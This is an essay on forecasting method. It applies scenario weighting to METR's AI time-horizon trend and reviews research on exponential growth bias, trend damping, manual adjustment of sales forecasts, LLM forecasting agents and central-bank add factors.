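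The 0% probability applies only to a stall that began on 20 April, since the reading doesn't rule out one that began on 9 May. A forecaster who takes the 0% at face value becomes nearly certain of growth only because her stall scenario had a fixed start date. She should restart the scenarios from the new position. If half of the May jump lasts, continued growth now gives about 8 hours and half speed about 4.3, while a stall leaves the record at 3.1. Restoring 10% to the stall and splitting the rest in the updated proportions gives weights of 71% for continued growth, 19% for half speed and 10% for a stall. The weighted mean of the three central estimates is about 7 hours.

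### Where the weights come from

One starting point is the trend's age. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. A formula that matches this rule gives a trend of age *T* a chance of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of surviving a further time *t*. METR's series was about 7.2 years old in April 2026, so the chance of a break before the end of the year, 0.7 years later, was about 9%. If we count only the faster growth since the start of 2024, the chance was about 23%. Both figures include the chance that growth speeds up. The invented 40% for slower growth and a stall is higher than either figure, so it was already cautious by this standard.

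The rule doesn't take causes into account, and here the causes are partly known. Someone who could see how close reinforcement learning was to taking up most of the training compute would have a much better basis for setting the probability of half-speed growth than the age of the trend, but few people outside the AI companies can see that. A published scenario can also be used to check the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* against events and found progress running at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario, which is a reason not to put a heavy weight on either a stall or an acceleration beyond the scenario's speed.

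Status-quo anchoring can also return through the weights. A forecaster who finds 6 hours uncomfortably high can leave the trend forecast alone and raise the weight on the stall until the answer feels right. She has then chosen the number first, though the result looks like careful reasoning about uncertainty. Setting the weights before calculating the median removes that temptation, or at least makes it harder to act on.

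Working out the probabilities that a low forecast implies shows how much anchoring it may contain. The expert panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. With a 30% probability on half speed and no spreads, a mean of 3.4 hours requires a probability of about 38% on a complete stall. The panel's members may not have thought in scenarios at all, and a mean isn't a median. Still, a forecaster who arrives at 3.4 hours can ask herself whether she believes there was about a 38% chance that AI progress on METR's tasks would stop completely in April 2026. If she doesn't, she should raise her forecast.

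## How people extend a graph by eye

A forecaster may look at the past values and continue them in her head, without a formula or written scenarios. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s, and two of the errors they found matter for a series like METR's. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Trend damping is the tendency to draw the future part of a trend flatter than its past part, even when the trend is a straight line.

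### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series and asked them to estimate a later value intuitively. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up, give an example of such a series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975. It multiplies by about 2.7 a year, so its value in 1980 should be 22,026. Their model of the error is simple. If a quantity really multiplies by e^*b* each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by

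*α*e^(*βb*)

where *β* is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and *α* is a constant, usually 1 or slightly more. For most people *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With *α* = 1, someone who saw the numbers would predict about 400 for 1980, and someone who saw the graph about 180. Repeating the last yearly rise of 93 five times gives 613, so people were doing roughly what they would do with a straight line, or worse.

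*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people extrapolate exponential series no better when they see a longer record. It attributes the error to people applying a steady growth factor that is too low from the start.

The bias also appears in household finances. If $100 earns 7% a year for 40 years, it grows to about $1,500, but someone who simply adds $7 a year expects $380. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more, save less and benefit more from financial advice, after controlling for many other characteristics. This is a correlation, and people who misjudge interest may differ in other ways that affect their borrowing.

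People are poor judges of how much help they need with problems involving exponential growth. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered participants help with the arithmetic for a fee, and the amount they were willing to pay had little relation to how much the help improved their answers. A forecaster therefore can't rely on her confidence to decide when to use a calculator.

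### Changing the wording or the chart

Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series so that they fell instead of rising. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 of these series, allowed 30 seconds for each, and told them not to use formulas. The median student's *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of students came close to the correct answers, but the weakest quarter improved little. In a second experiment, 27 students compared rising and falling curves that would reach the edge of a graph at the same moment, and in 67% of the comparisons they expected the falling curve to reach it first.

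METR's time horizon can be inverted in the same way. A 40-hour work week divides into about 27 stretches of 1.5 hours. At the 6 hours the trend forecasts for the end of 2026, it would divide into about 7. That drop may be easier to believe than a fourfold rise, because a steady percentage decline already flattens on an ordinary chart, so people's habit of flattening trends does less harm. But inversion doesn't always help. O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1997) found in *Going up–going down* that people have significant difficulty with downward-sloping series.

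The COVID-19 pandemic prompted new tests of remedies. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which some people read a daily growth rate and others read the equivalent doubling time. Between 102 and 116 people answered each question. The correct answers are consistent with 974 starting cases and a 30-day forecast. The table's last column gives the number of doublings implied by each median answer as a percentage of the true number, so 100% means the median answer was correct.

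| Wording | Correct answer | Median answer | People with the bias | Share of doublings seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% | 63% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% | 105% |
| Cases grow 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% | 39% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% | 80% |

Doubling times helped a lot, probably because people can count doublings. But the median answer for fast growth was still too low by a factor of four.

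People were even worse at judging how much a slowdown would change. Asked how many cases they would avoid if growth fell from 26% to 9% a day, they gave a median answer of 8,600, when the correct answer was 986,330. The median was 82,000 when growth was expressed as doubling times. An earlier experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared people's answers to this kind of question with their own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Depending on the wording, 66% or 76% of them gave a figure smaller than the difference between their two forecasts. A forecaster who writes growth and slowdown scenarios should therefore calculate their central values, because intuitive estimates will probably be too close together.

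Telling people about the bias has some effect. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, one group read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth in case numbers, and that American cases were doubling every three days. All participants then guessed the number of cases for 17 to 23 March 2020. The instruction changed the guesses, mainly by changing their curvature, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the doubling time.

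Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated the target most on linear scales, especially when the epidemic was already advanced, and could come close to it on logarithmic scales.

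A logarithmic chart can also mislead, since someone who reads it like a linear one sees rapid growth as a gentle slope. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* tested people with a background in the humanities or in formal sciences and found that either scale can strongly distort how they read a graph when it is used in the wrong context. For METR's series, a logarithmic chart is a good way to draw the line, but the forecaster should read the forecast off the axis in hours and check that she believes it.

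### Flattening ordinary trends

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that combined three kinds of trend, three levels of randomness and two ways of drawing the graph. The students' forecasts differed from simple regression in how they responded to the trend and the drawing, but not in how they responded to the randomness. The widths of their confidence intervals depended heavily on the trend and too little on the randomness, which is a separate problem for anyone who wants a person to estimate the range of error.

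Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, cite this study among those in which people forecast values below rising trend lines and above falling ones. They ran three online experiments to find out why. Participants saw a graph of 50 past values of a company's sales or profits and clicked where they expected the next eight to be.

Their second experiment gives the clearest measure of the error. It had 299 British participants, and 243 remained after extreme answers were removed. The most accurate tenth earned a bonus. Each person saw straight lines of five different slopes, with varying amounts of noise around them. One group saw mostly shallow lines and the other mostly steep ones, but both saw slopes of 3.0 and 3.8. The table gives the average slope people drew, in pixels per period.

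| True slope | Shallow group, low noise | Shallow group, high noise | Steep group, low noise | Steep group, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | | |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | | |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | | |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People flattened the steepest line by 13% when there was little noise and by 21% when there was more. They made the shallowest lines steeper, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. These results are compatible with Ciccione and colleagues' finding of little bias on straight trends, since the errors on moderate slopes were small.

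### Why people flatten trends

In the table, people extended a line with a slope of 0.6 as if its slope were 0.89, or 1.20 with more noise. This counts against one explanation of trend damping, that it is a form of status-quo anchoring in which people start from the last point on the graph and move too little away from it. Anchoring would make people underestimate shallower slopes by less, but never overestimate them.

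Another possible explanation is the design of the experiments. People who see many lines in one session may drift towards the average slope, which would flatten the steep lines and steepen the shallow ones. This drift is a sensible response to noise when the lines have something in common. The table supports this explanation, because people drew a line with a slope of 3.8 at 3.15 when the other lines were shallow and at 3.90 when they were steep.

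Harvey and Reimers therefore ran a third experiment in which each of 1,265 people saw only one series and so had no session average to drift towards. People still flattened straight lines and steepening curves, which means the choice of series cannot be the whole cause.

Harvey and Reimers favour a third explanation, that people learn from real series to expect growth to fade. Populations, tumours and sales grow quickly at first and then level off, so when a line looks steeper than people are used to, they draw its continuation flatter. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who showed people in Canada and Israel food prices that had risen exponentially over four years. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived with much higher inflation, were closer. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that experience shapes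 these forecasts.

Anchoring combined with a pull towards the session average can still explain most of the data. In the experiments with many lines, that pull can explain why people steepened shallow ones. Only the third experiment removed it, and there the reversal appeared on curves that were levelling off. That reversal became statistically significant only after Harvey and Reimers removed the more extreme forecasts.

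A rough calculation from the table points the same way. Suppose people draw

slope drawn = *w* × slope shown + (1 − *w*) × typical slope

Fitting this to the average answers gives a *w* of about 0.75 when there is little noise and between 0.4 and 0.6 when there is more. The typical slope comes out at about 2.3 in the shallow group, almost exactly the average of the lines they saw, and between 3.2 and 4.0 in the steep group, below their average of 4.6. So something besides the session's average was pulling the steep lines down, possibly an expectation from outside the laboratory or the last point on the graph.

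Each cause suggests a different remedy. If forecasters anchor on the latest value, they should start from the trend forecast instead. If they expect growth to fade because it usually does, they have a real argument, and it is useful to ask whether it applies to the series in question.

### When flattening by eye pays off

People who extend a graph by eye tend to flatten its trend, and for many real series this is reasonable. Damped trend models beat undamped ones in the large forecasting competitions, and Harvey and Reimers note that Gardner and McKenzie had already found this at longer horizons for the 1,001 series in the first of those competitions. Harvey and Reimers conclude that trends in a limited stretch of real data are, on average, steeper than they would be over a longer stretch. Experiments on trend damping mostly use artificial series whose trends never end, so they count damping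 as an error even though it would often improve a forecast of real sales.

How much to flatten a trend depends on how likely it is to last. If the penalty is the squared error in doublings, the best single forecast is the average number of doublings across the possible futures. The weights used earlier for the METR question were 60% on continued growth, 30% on half speed and 10% on a stall, which give an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5 doublings by the end of 2026. The forecaster should therefore keep 75% of the trend's doublings, which gives about 4.2 hours. She should keep only half if she thinks a complete stall is as likely as continued growth.

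People who flatten a trend by eye make no such calculation. In the table, how much they flattened it depended on the noise in the data, which is reasonable, and on the other lines they happened to have seen, which often isn't. A forecaster who has spent the morning on unemployment and election polls may extend METR's series with a flatter line than one who has spent it on chip production.

As with anchoring on the present value, the error is larger when the series grows faster. If a series grows by 2% a year, halving its growth rate lowers a ten-year forecast by about 9%. If it keeps doubling every few months, halving its growth rate makes the forecast too low by the square root of the total growth, which is a factor of two after a fourfold rise and a factor of ten after a hundredfold rise.

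### The METR question with half the growth

If a forecaster halves the growth rate of METR's 80% time horizon, her forecast doubles every 8.4 months instead of every 4.2. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, she would forecast 3 hours for 31 December, as in the half-speed scenario, compared with 6 hours on the trend. She would forecast 4 hours for April 2027 and 11 hours for April 2028, compared with 11 and 79 hours on the trend.

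METR's 8 May measurement was already above her forecast for December. A person with the *β* of 0.20 that Timmers and Wagenaar describe would have done worse, forecasting 2 hours because they would have treated two doublings as 0.4 of a doubling. Someone who plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale and flattened the line by 13 to 21%, as people did with the steepest line in the table, would have forecast 4.5 to 5 hours.

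The expert panel's median of 3.4 hours is close to the half-growth answer. It amounts to 1.18 doublings, or 59% of the number the 4.2-month trend gives. The median alone does not show whether panelists flattened a trend. It was also close to METR's slowest trend, so a panelist who trusted the longer record would have given a similar forecast with hardly any damping. Others may have expected a slowdown for specific reasons, or doubted that METR would test many new models before the end of the year.

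### What is unknown about skilled forecasters

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and several of the tasks didn't allow the tools a serious forecaster would use. Timmers and Wagenaar's students had half a minute and no formulas. A panelist has time and a spreadsheet, and AI researchers are used to logarithmic charts, so their errors should be smaller than those in the laboratory.

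In their review chapter *Judgmental Forecasting*, Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock find contradictory results on the quality of expert judgment, which they think could come from differences in the tasks and methods. One study they cite found that currency professionals and academics outperformed several statistical techniques when given only the same data. That result may not apply to technology measures that double every few months, because exchange rates do not grow that fast and the participants were practised in reading price charts.

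Superforecasters may make a different error, because starting from base rates pulls a forecast towards the typical series. This may explain their low forecasts of training spending in the 2022 tournament, but they may instead have seen the trend and flattened it, never started from it, or had reasons to expect spending to slow. An experiment like Harvey and Reimers' third could help separate these explanations by asking superforecasters to extend a steadily doubling series, once with its real name on the axis and once without.

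## When adjusting a model's forecast by hand helps

Judgmental adjustment means changing a model's forecast by hand, whereas people who extend a graph by eye produce the whole forecast themselves. Economists adjust the forecasts of large economic models this way, and they call the number they add an add factor. Most of the evidence comes from companies that forecast weekly or monthly sales, because they make thousands of forecasts and soon learn the outcomes.

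Forecast value added is the model's error minus the error of the adjusted forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a model that forecasts 600 units, a planner who raises this to 650, and actual sales of 580. The error grows from 20 to 70 units, so the forecast value added is −50 units. An adjustment makes the forecast worse if it goes in the wrong direction, or if it goes in the right direction but overshoots the outcome by more than the model had missed it.

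### Four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies in Britain: a pharmaceutical firm, a food firm, a maker of cleaning products and a retail chain. Each company used software to forecast a product's sales from its past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the forecasts and changed some of them. On average, the changes improved accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. Large changes helped more than small ones, and downward changes helped more than upward ones.

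The table comes from an earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. It covers forecasts one month ahead for the manufacturers and one week ahead for the retailer. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the averages leave out the most extreme 2%.

| Type of change | Number | Average error, model | Average error, adjusted | Median error, model | Median error, adjusted |
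|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward changes lowered the median error but raised the average error, because a minority were far too large. Upward and downward changes together reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Banning upward changes would have increased that reduction to about 9 points across all the forecasts the planners changed. Fildes and Goodwin write that it would have been more than 20 points, but that figure covers only the forecasts the planners lowered.

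Percentage errors also exaggerate the difference between upward and downward adjustments. A forecast of 100 when sales are 50 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 50 when sales are 100 has an error of 50%. Correcting a forecast that is too high therefore reduces the percentage error more. But a difference remains without this effect, since the manufacturers' planners moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 34% of their upward changes and 28% of their downward ones.

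In the same count, larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 55% of the smaller half went in the right direction, hardly better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger half. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong.

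The retailer's upward changes doubled its average error, but its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling the result a forecast. A similar confusion could arise with the METR question. Someone planning safety measures may want a time horizon that AI has only a small chance of exceeding, such as the 10.7 hours at the top of the trend forecast's range. That number is useful for planning but is a poor forecast of the record.

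### Less favourable results

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them using the same method. Manual adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked.

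Results varied greatly among the data sets. In an earlier version of the pooled study, quoted in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024), adjustment added value in 16.5% to 84.4% of cases, presumably counted by product. So a company can't infer from the overall average whether its own planners' adjustments help.

In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, Franses and Legerstee (2010) studied a pharmaceutical company whose headquarters sent model forecasts for each SKU (stock keeping unit, a single product line) to its experts in 35 countries. The experts' forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's and more often less accurate, because the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution.

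The quality of the models probably explains part of the difference from the British manufacturers, because a planner can look skilful by correcting a poor model. According to *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011), the headquarters software refitted a range of models every month and chose among them by recent performance. The British companies had not tuned their software to their data, and at the retailer a forecast of no change was more accurate than the software's.

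Franses and Legerstee also found that smaller differences between expert and model went with smaller errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British study's finding that large changes help most, because that study compared individual changes, whereas Franses and Legerstee compared average behaviour across 194 combinations of country and product category. In a survey of 42 of the company's experts, 22 said they did not use the model's forecast as an input, and these experts tended to differ from it by a lot. Large differences at that company often arose because experts had ignored the model rather than because they had important news.

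### Why people change forecasts without new information

Planners have private information. The British companies, except the pharmaceutical firm, named promotions as the main reason for changing a forecast. They also mentioned price changes, weather and stock levels. The problem is that people also change forecasts for several other reasons.

One explanation is optimism. Planners hear about a promotion from colleagues in sales and marketing, who want it to succeed. Some wrong changes may only have been early, because the promotion took effect a month later than planned. But when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast the month after a wrong change, they were wrong again 43% of the time, so bad timing cannot explain much.

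People also tend to find causes for random movements. After Saddam Hussein was captured in December 2003, Bloomberg News used his capture to explain a rise in the price of US Treasury bonds and, half an hour later, a fall. Fildes and Goodwin, who repeat this story, saw the same habit in review meetings, where planners studied the latest sales movements closely and often ignored older data. Some of the statistical models used only six months of sales, which gave them little chance of finding a pattern.

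Planners may also adjust forecasts to show that they are doing their job. Many changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin compare them to leaving a calling card. A consultant told them that people in meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and, as they tire, approve later ones with little scrutiny. This is an anecdote, but the pattern would be hard to explain if planners made changes only in response to news about the products.

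Forecasters also make adjustments in response to the last forecast's error, according to *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk on the pooled data. If that error was random, it doesn't help predict the next one. Habit may influence adjustments even more. In the pharmaceutical data, an expert's own earlier changes influenced her current change about three times as much as the model's past errors did. A change that follows from last month's change is unlikely to be a response to news.

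Franses and Legerstee (2013) added experts' past contributions to SKU-level forecasting models as extra variables, to look for knowledge the models lacked. They concluded that, on average, the experts' knowledge was not linked to anything the models systematically left out. This doesn't rule out useful knowledge of single events, which leave no systematic gap for a model to fill.

### Restricting and recording changes

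The simplest remedy is to make changes slightly harder. Goodwin (2000) tested three procedures in an experiment where special events disturbed otherwise regular series. Accuracy improved when the model's forecast stood unless people explicitly asked to change it, and when they had to record a reason for changing it. Asking people for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful. Feedback alone may not be enough. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful changes even though a display showed that the changes were making their forecasts less accurate and losing them money.

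Asking forecasters to record a reason for each adjustment helps only if they do it. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said that their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four British companies did so effectively. Three of their systems had a notes field, but planners filled it in so erratically that they could not use it to explain their past changes to the researchers.

There is less evidence for limiting the size of changes. Fildes and colleagues tested several corrections on forecasts they had held back from the rest of their analysis. The table gives the manufacturers' average percentage errors.

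| Forecast | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Planners' adjusted forecast | 42.5% | 29.8% |
| Every change halved | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Smallest half of changes cancelled | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Half of wrong-direction changes cancelled | 35.0% | 28.6% |
| Formula that reweights model and planner | 32.9% | 28.6% |

Halving the planners' changes made the forecasts they had raised more accurate and the forecasts they had lowered much less accurate. Cancelling the smallest changes made both groups of forecasts less accurate, so a minimum size for changes is better justified as a way to save time. The pharmaceutical firm alone held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Cancelling changes made in the wrong direction is only a benchmark, since nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

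The reweighting formula used earlier data to estimate how much weight to give planners' information, separately for good and bad news. It was the best correction overall. For upward changes, its median error was about two points lower than the model alone had, but its average error was no lower.

Decomposition means splitting a judgment into parts and estimating each separately. For example, the retailer's planners could have forecast demand first and then decided how much extra stock to hold. Fildes and colleagues also recommend a separate estimate for each source of market information, so that planners don't double-count or omit a cause. The proposal is reasonable, but their data do not test it because none of the four companies did this.

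### Giving the model the same weight every time

A person can have good private information and still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average the two with a constant weight:

final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

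Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 units for each of two products. The forecaster expects 140 for the first because she knows it will be on promotion. She has no special information about the second, but guesses 120. If she averages her forecasts with the algorithm's (*w* = 0.5), she gets 120 and 110. If her information about the promotion is sound and the algorithm is better on ordinary products, the right answers are 140 and 100. Averaging gives the algorithm too much weight for the promoted product and too little for the other.

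Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's raised participants' prediction error by 20 to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which information the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even when they could not see how it worked. A third experiment cut error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to depart from the algorithm. That private information was valuable by design, whereas planners often have to judge whether theirs is. Still, forecasters can easily apply the remedy to a trend forecast by finding out which data it used before they change it.

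### Language models that adjust forecasts

Software can reject forecast changes that lack a reason. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the travel company Trip.com. The forecasting model TimesFM produces a baseline, and a language-model agent proposes revisions. The agent cannot alter past data or the baseline. It can only multiply, add to, cap or replace the forecast on stated dates, and each proposal records the event, dates, expected direction, evidence and the agent's confidence. When the actual figures arrive, the system stores how well the revision did, and the agent can look this up next time.

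One test used daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route for 23 days from 1 February 2026, a period that included the Spring Festival. The average percentage error during the holiday was 263% for TimesFM, 156% for Prophet (a statistical model that had holiday information) and 33% for the agent. The agent made two changes based on earlier years, one for the decline before the holiday and one for the holiday itself. TimesFM had forecast that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level throughout the holiday, so a planner who remembered the previous year could also have improved on its forecast greatly. Liao and colleagues did not compare the agent with such a planner.

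In *TimeRSI* (2026), an agent wrote a rule that sets a customer's forecast to zero on certain American holidays, but only if the data contain at least four past holidays and at least 80% of them had zero orders. For 4 July 2024, TimesFM's median forecast was 195 orders. The rule gave zero, which was correct. The researchers selected this example and several others, so it is little evidence of how often agents get such rules right.

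Other designs make the reason for an adjustment harder to inspect. In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model summarises the past week's news and coming holidays, and a neural network uses the summary to correct the demand forecast, without anyone having to justify the correction.

The language model may add little to a forecasting system. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study that removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. But agents may be less easily swayed by an unsupported story than a planner is by an enthusiastic colleague. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents estimated account figures in six audit cases, though they did not make forecasts. They kept to the audit team's expectation when they had only the management's explanation, and revised their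 estimates when three documents supported that explanation.

### A test for an adjustment

The holiday adjustments that worked had a cause, a size and a date. A forecaster can apply the same test to a trend forecast, adjusting it only if she can name a cause the data do not already reflect, estimate how much it will change the forecast, and say when it will take effect.

Suppose a trend model forecasts that METR's 80% time horizon will be 6 hours at the end of the year, and on 20 April 2026 an AI company announces a stronger model for the autumn. Raising the forecast because of the announcement would count the same information twice, since horizons have doubled every few months because companies kept releasing stronger models, and the trend already reflects most of that effect. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn of the same error when a forecast passes through several departments and more than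 one adjusts it for the same reason. This is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of information as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of when AI advice helps a person.

The exact release date may still add information that the trend lacks. If a record model were released two weeks before the end of December instead of two months before, the trend forecast would rise from 6 hours to about 7.7, provided that METR could measure the model in time.

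A measurement would be better grounds for an adjustment than the company's announcement praising its own model, which is much like a sales department's hopes for a promotion. If the forecaster had known on 20 April that METR was about to report 3.1 hours, she would have known the size and date to use, and could have raised her forecast to about 8 hours.

Now suppose she lowers the forecast to 4 hours because she feels that growth must slow. She has no specific cause or date in mind, and she chose the size of the change because it felt right. The British companies offer some evidence against such changes. When planners moved a forecast in the direction of the latest movement in sales, the median error fell by 6 points after a rise and 12 after a fall. When they moved it the other way, which amounts to damping by hand, accuracy hardly changed. Fildes and colleagues suspect that changes in the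 direction of the latest movement did well because the event behind them had already begun to affect sales.

She can try to find a reason for her feeling that isn't already reflected in the trend line. Suppose she thinks that the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning will level off on 1 September, and that the doubling time will then return from 4.2 months to METR's long-run figure of 197 days. The horizon would double about 1.05 times by September and 0.61 times afterwards, reaching 4.7 hours at the end of the year. This slowdown lowers the forecast by less than a quarter. To get down to the expert panel's 3.4 hours, she would have to assume an earlier or much sharper slowdown and explain why.

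If a forecaster expects a slowdown but can't say when it will happen, a mixture forecast represents that uncertainty better than a manual adjustment. Having a specific reason for an adjustment doesn't guarantee that it will improve the forecast, as forecasters found when they expected companies to hide high Cybench scores.

### From monthly sales to yearly questions

The advice to distrust upward adjustments does not carry over directly to technology forecasting, because it reflects the optimism of people who want to sell things. Forecasters of AI test scores have mostly expected too little progress, so adjustments that predict less progress deserve more suspicion there. For hydrogen and carbon capture, optimistic adjustments deserve more suspicion. A more general version of the advice is to be strictest about adjustments in the direction in which one's group usually errs, or that one would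 like to be true.

The threshold for a small change also differs. The manufacturers' median upward change was 20%, which equals only about five weeks of growth in METR's horizon at a doubling time of 4.2 months. The trend forecast for the end of 2026 is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 either way, so debating a 20% change to it is a poor use of time.

Judgment may do somewhat better at longer horizons. The British study covers only forecasts one period ahead. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) compared several horizons and found that the experts' changes reduced accuracy at all of them, but least at the longest. When the changes did help significantly, they helped most at the longest horizons. Even these horizons were only months long, and the products had a steady flow of orders, so the findings may not apply to forecasts of a technology several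 years ahead.

Technology questions also have few past cases from which to estimate the size of an effect. A planner can look up what earlier promotions did, and the Trip.com agent had two earlier Spring Festivals in its data, but reinforcement learning has levelled off at most once. A rule as strict as the one in *TimeRSI*, which required four holidays, would block nearly every adjustment to an AI forecast, including some good ones. The forecaster has to accept a rougher estimate of the effect's size, which is a reason to make only part of the change.

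A technology forecaster also learns slowly whether her adjustments help. If 60% of them went in the right direction, she would need about 190 outcomes for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that she was doing better than random guessing. A planner with 250 products can collect that many in a month or two. At ten adjusted forecasts a year, she would need about 19 years, and longer if several of the questions depend on the same advance in AI.

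## How central banks adjust their economic models

Central banks also learn slowly whether their adjustments help, since quarterly forecasts can be checked against only four outcomes a year. But their economists have adjusted models for decades, and some have kept both the unadjusted and adjusted forecasts, so their accuracy can be compared.

### One equation and its add factor

Suppose a central bank's staff forecast inflation, measured each quarter at an annual rate, with a single equation. The numbers are invented.

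*πₜ* = 0.6 + 0.7*πₜ₋₁* + 0.1*gₜ* + *aₜ*

Here *πₜ* is inflation in quarter *t*, and *gₜ* is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain. When *g* and *a* are both zero, inflation settles at 2%.

For a past quarter, *a* is the residual, the part of inflation that the equation did not account for. If inflation went from 2% to 2.2% while *g* was zero, the residual was 0.2 points. Future residuals are unknown, so a pure model forecast sets them to zero. If an economist enters a different number, that number is called an add factor.

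Last quarter's miss affects the forecast even without an add factor, because the equation starts from 2.2% and gives 2.14% for the next quarter. Forecasters who use an add factor also assume that the equation will keep missing. The table shows how many points each of three add factors would add to the inflation forecast.

| Add factor | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
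| 0.2 in the first quarter only | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 at first, halving every quarter | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 in every quarter | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The effect of the first change has nearly disappeared after two years. The effect of the last keeps growing towards 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.67 points, more than three times the size of the change itself.

A formula can also set the path of add factors. Reifschneider, Stockton and Wilcox (1996), in *Econometric Models and the Monetary Policy Process*, describe one that staff at the US Federal Reserve had just developed. It uses ten years of data to estimate how much of each residual carries over to the next quarter, with about half the weight on the latest three years. It then averages this estimate with zero, the value if residuals are unpredictable, and gives zero more weight when the estimate is imprecise. If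 the estimate is one half and the two get equal weight, a residual of 0.2 leads to an add factor of 0.05 in the next quarter and about 0.01 in the one after.

### Reasons for an add factor

Central banks most often adjust a model because its forecasts have repeatedly missed in the same direction, which may mean that the economy has changed. In the United States, new kinds of mortgage and the end of Regulation Q, which had capped the interest banks could pay depositors, changed how housing demand behaved. Reifschneider and colleagues at the Federal Reserve wrote in 1996 that the staff were still struggling to understand the change. Past data could not show its size, so a person had to estimate it.

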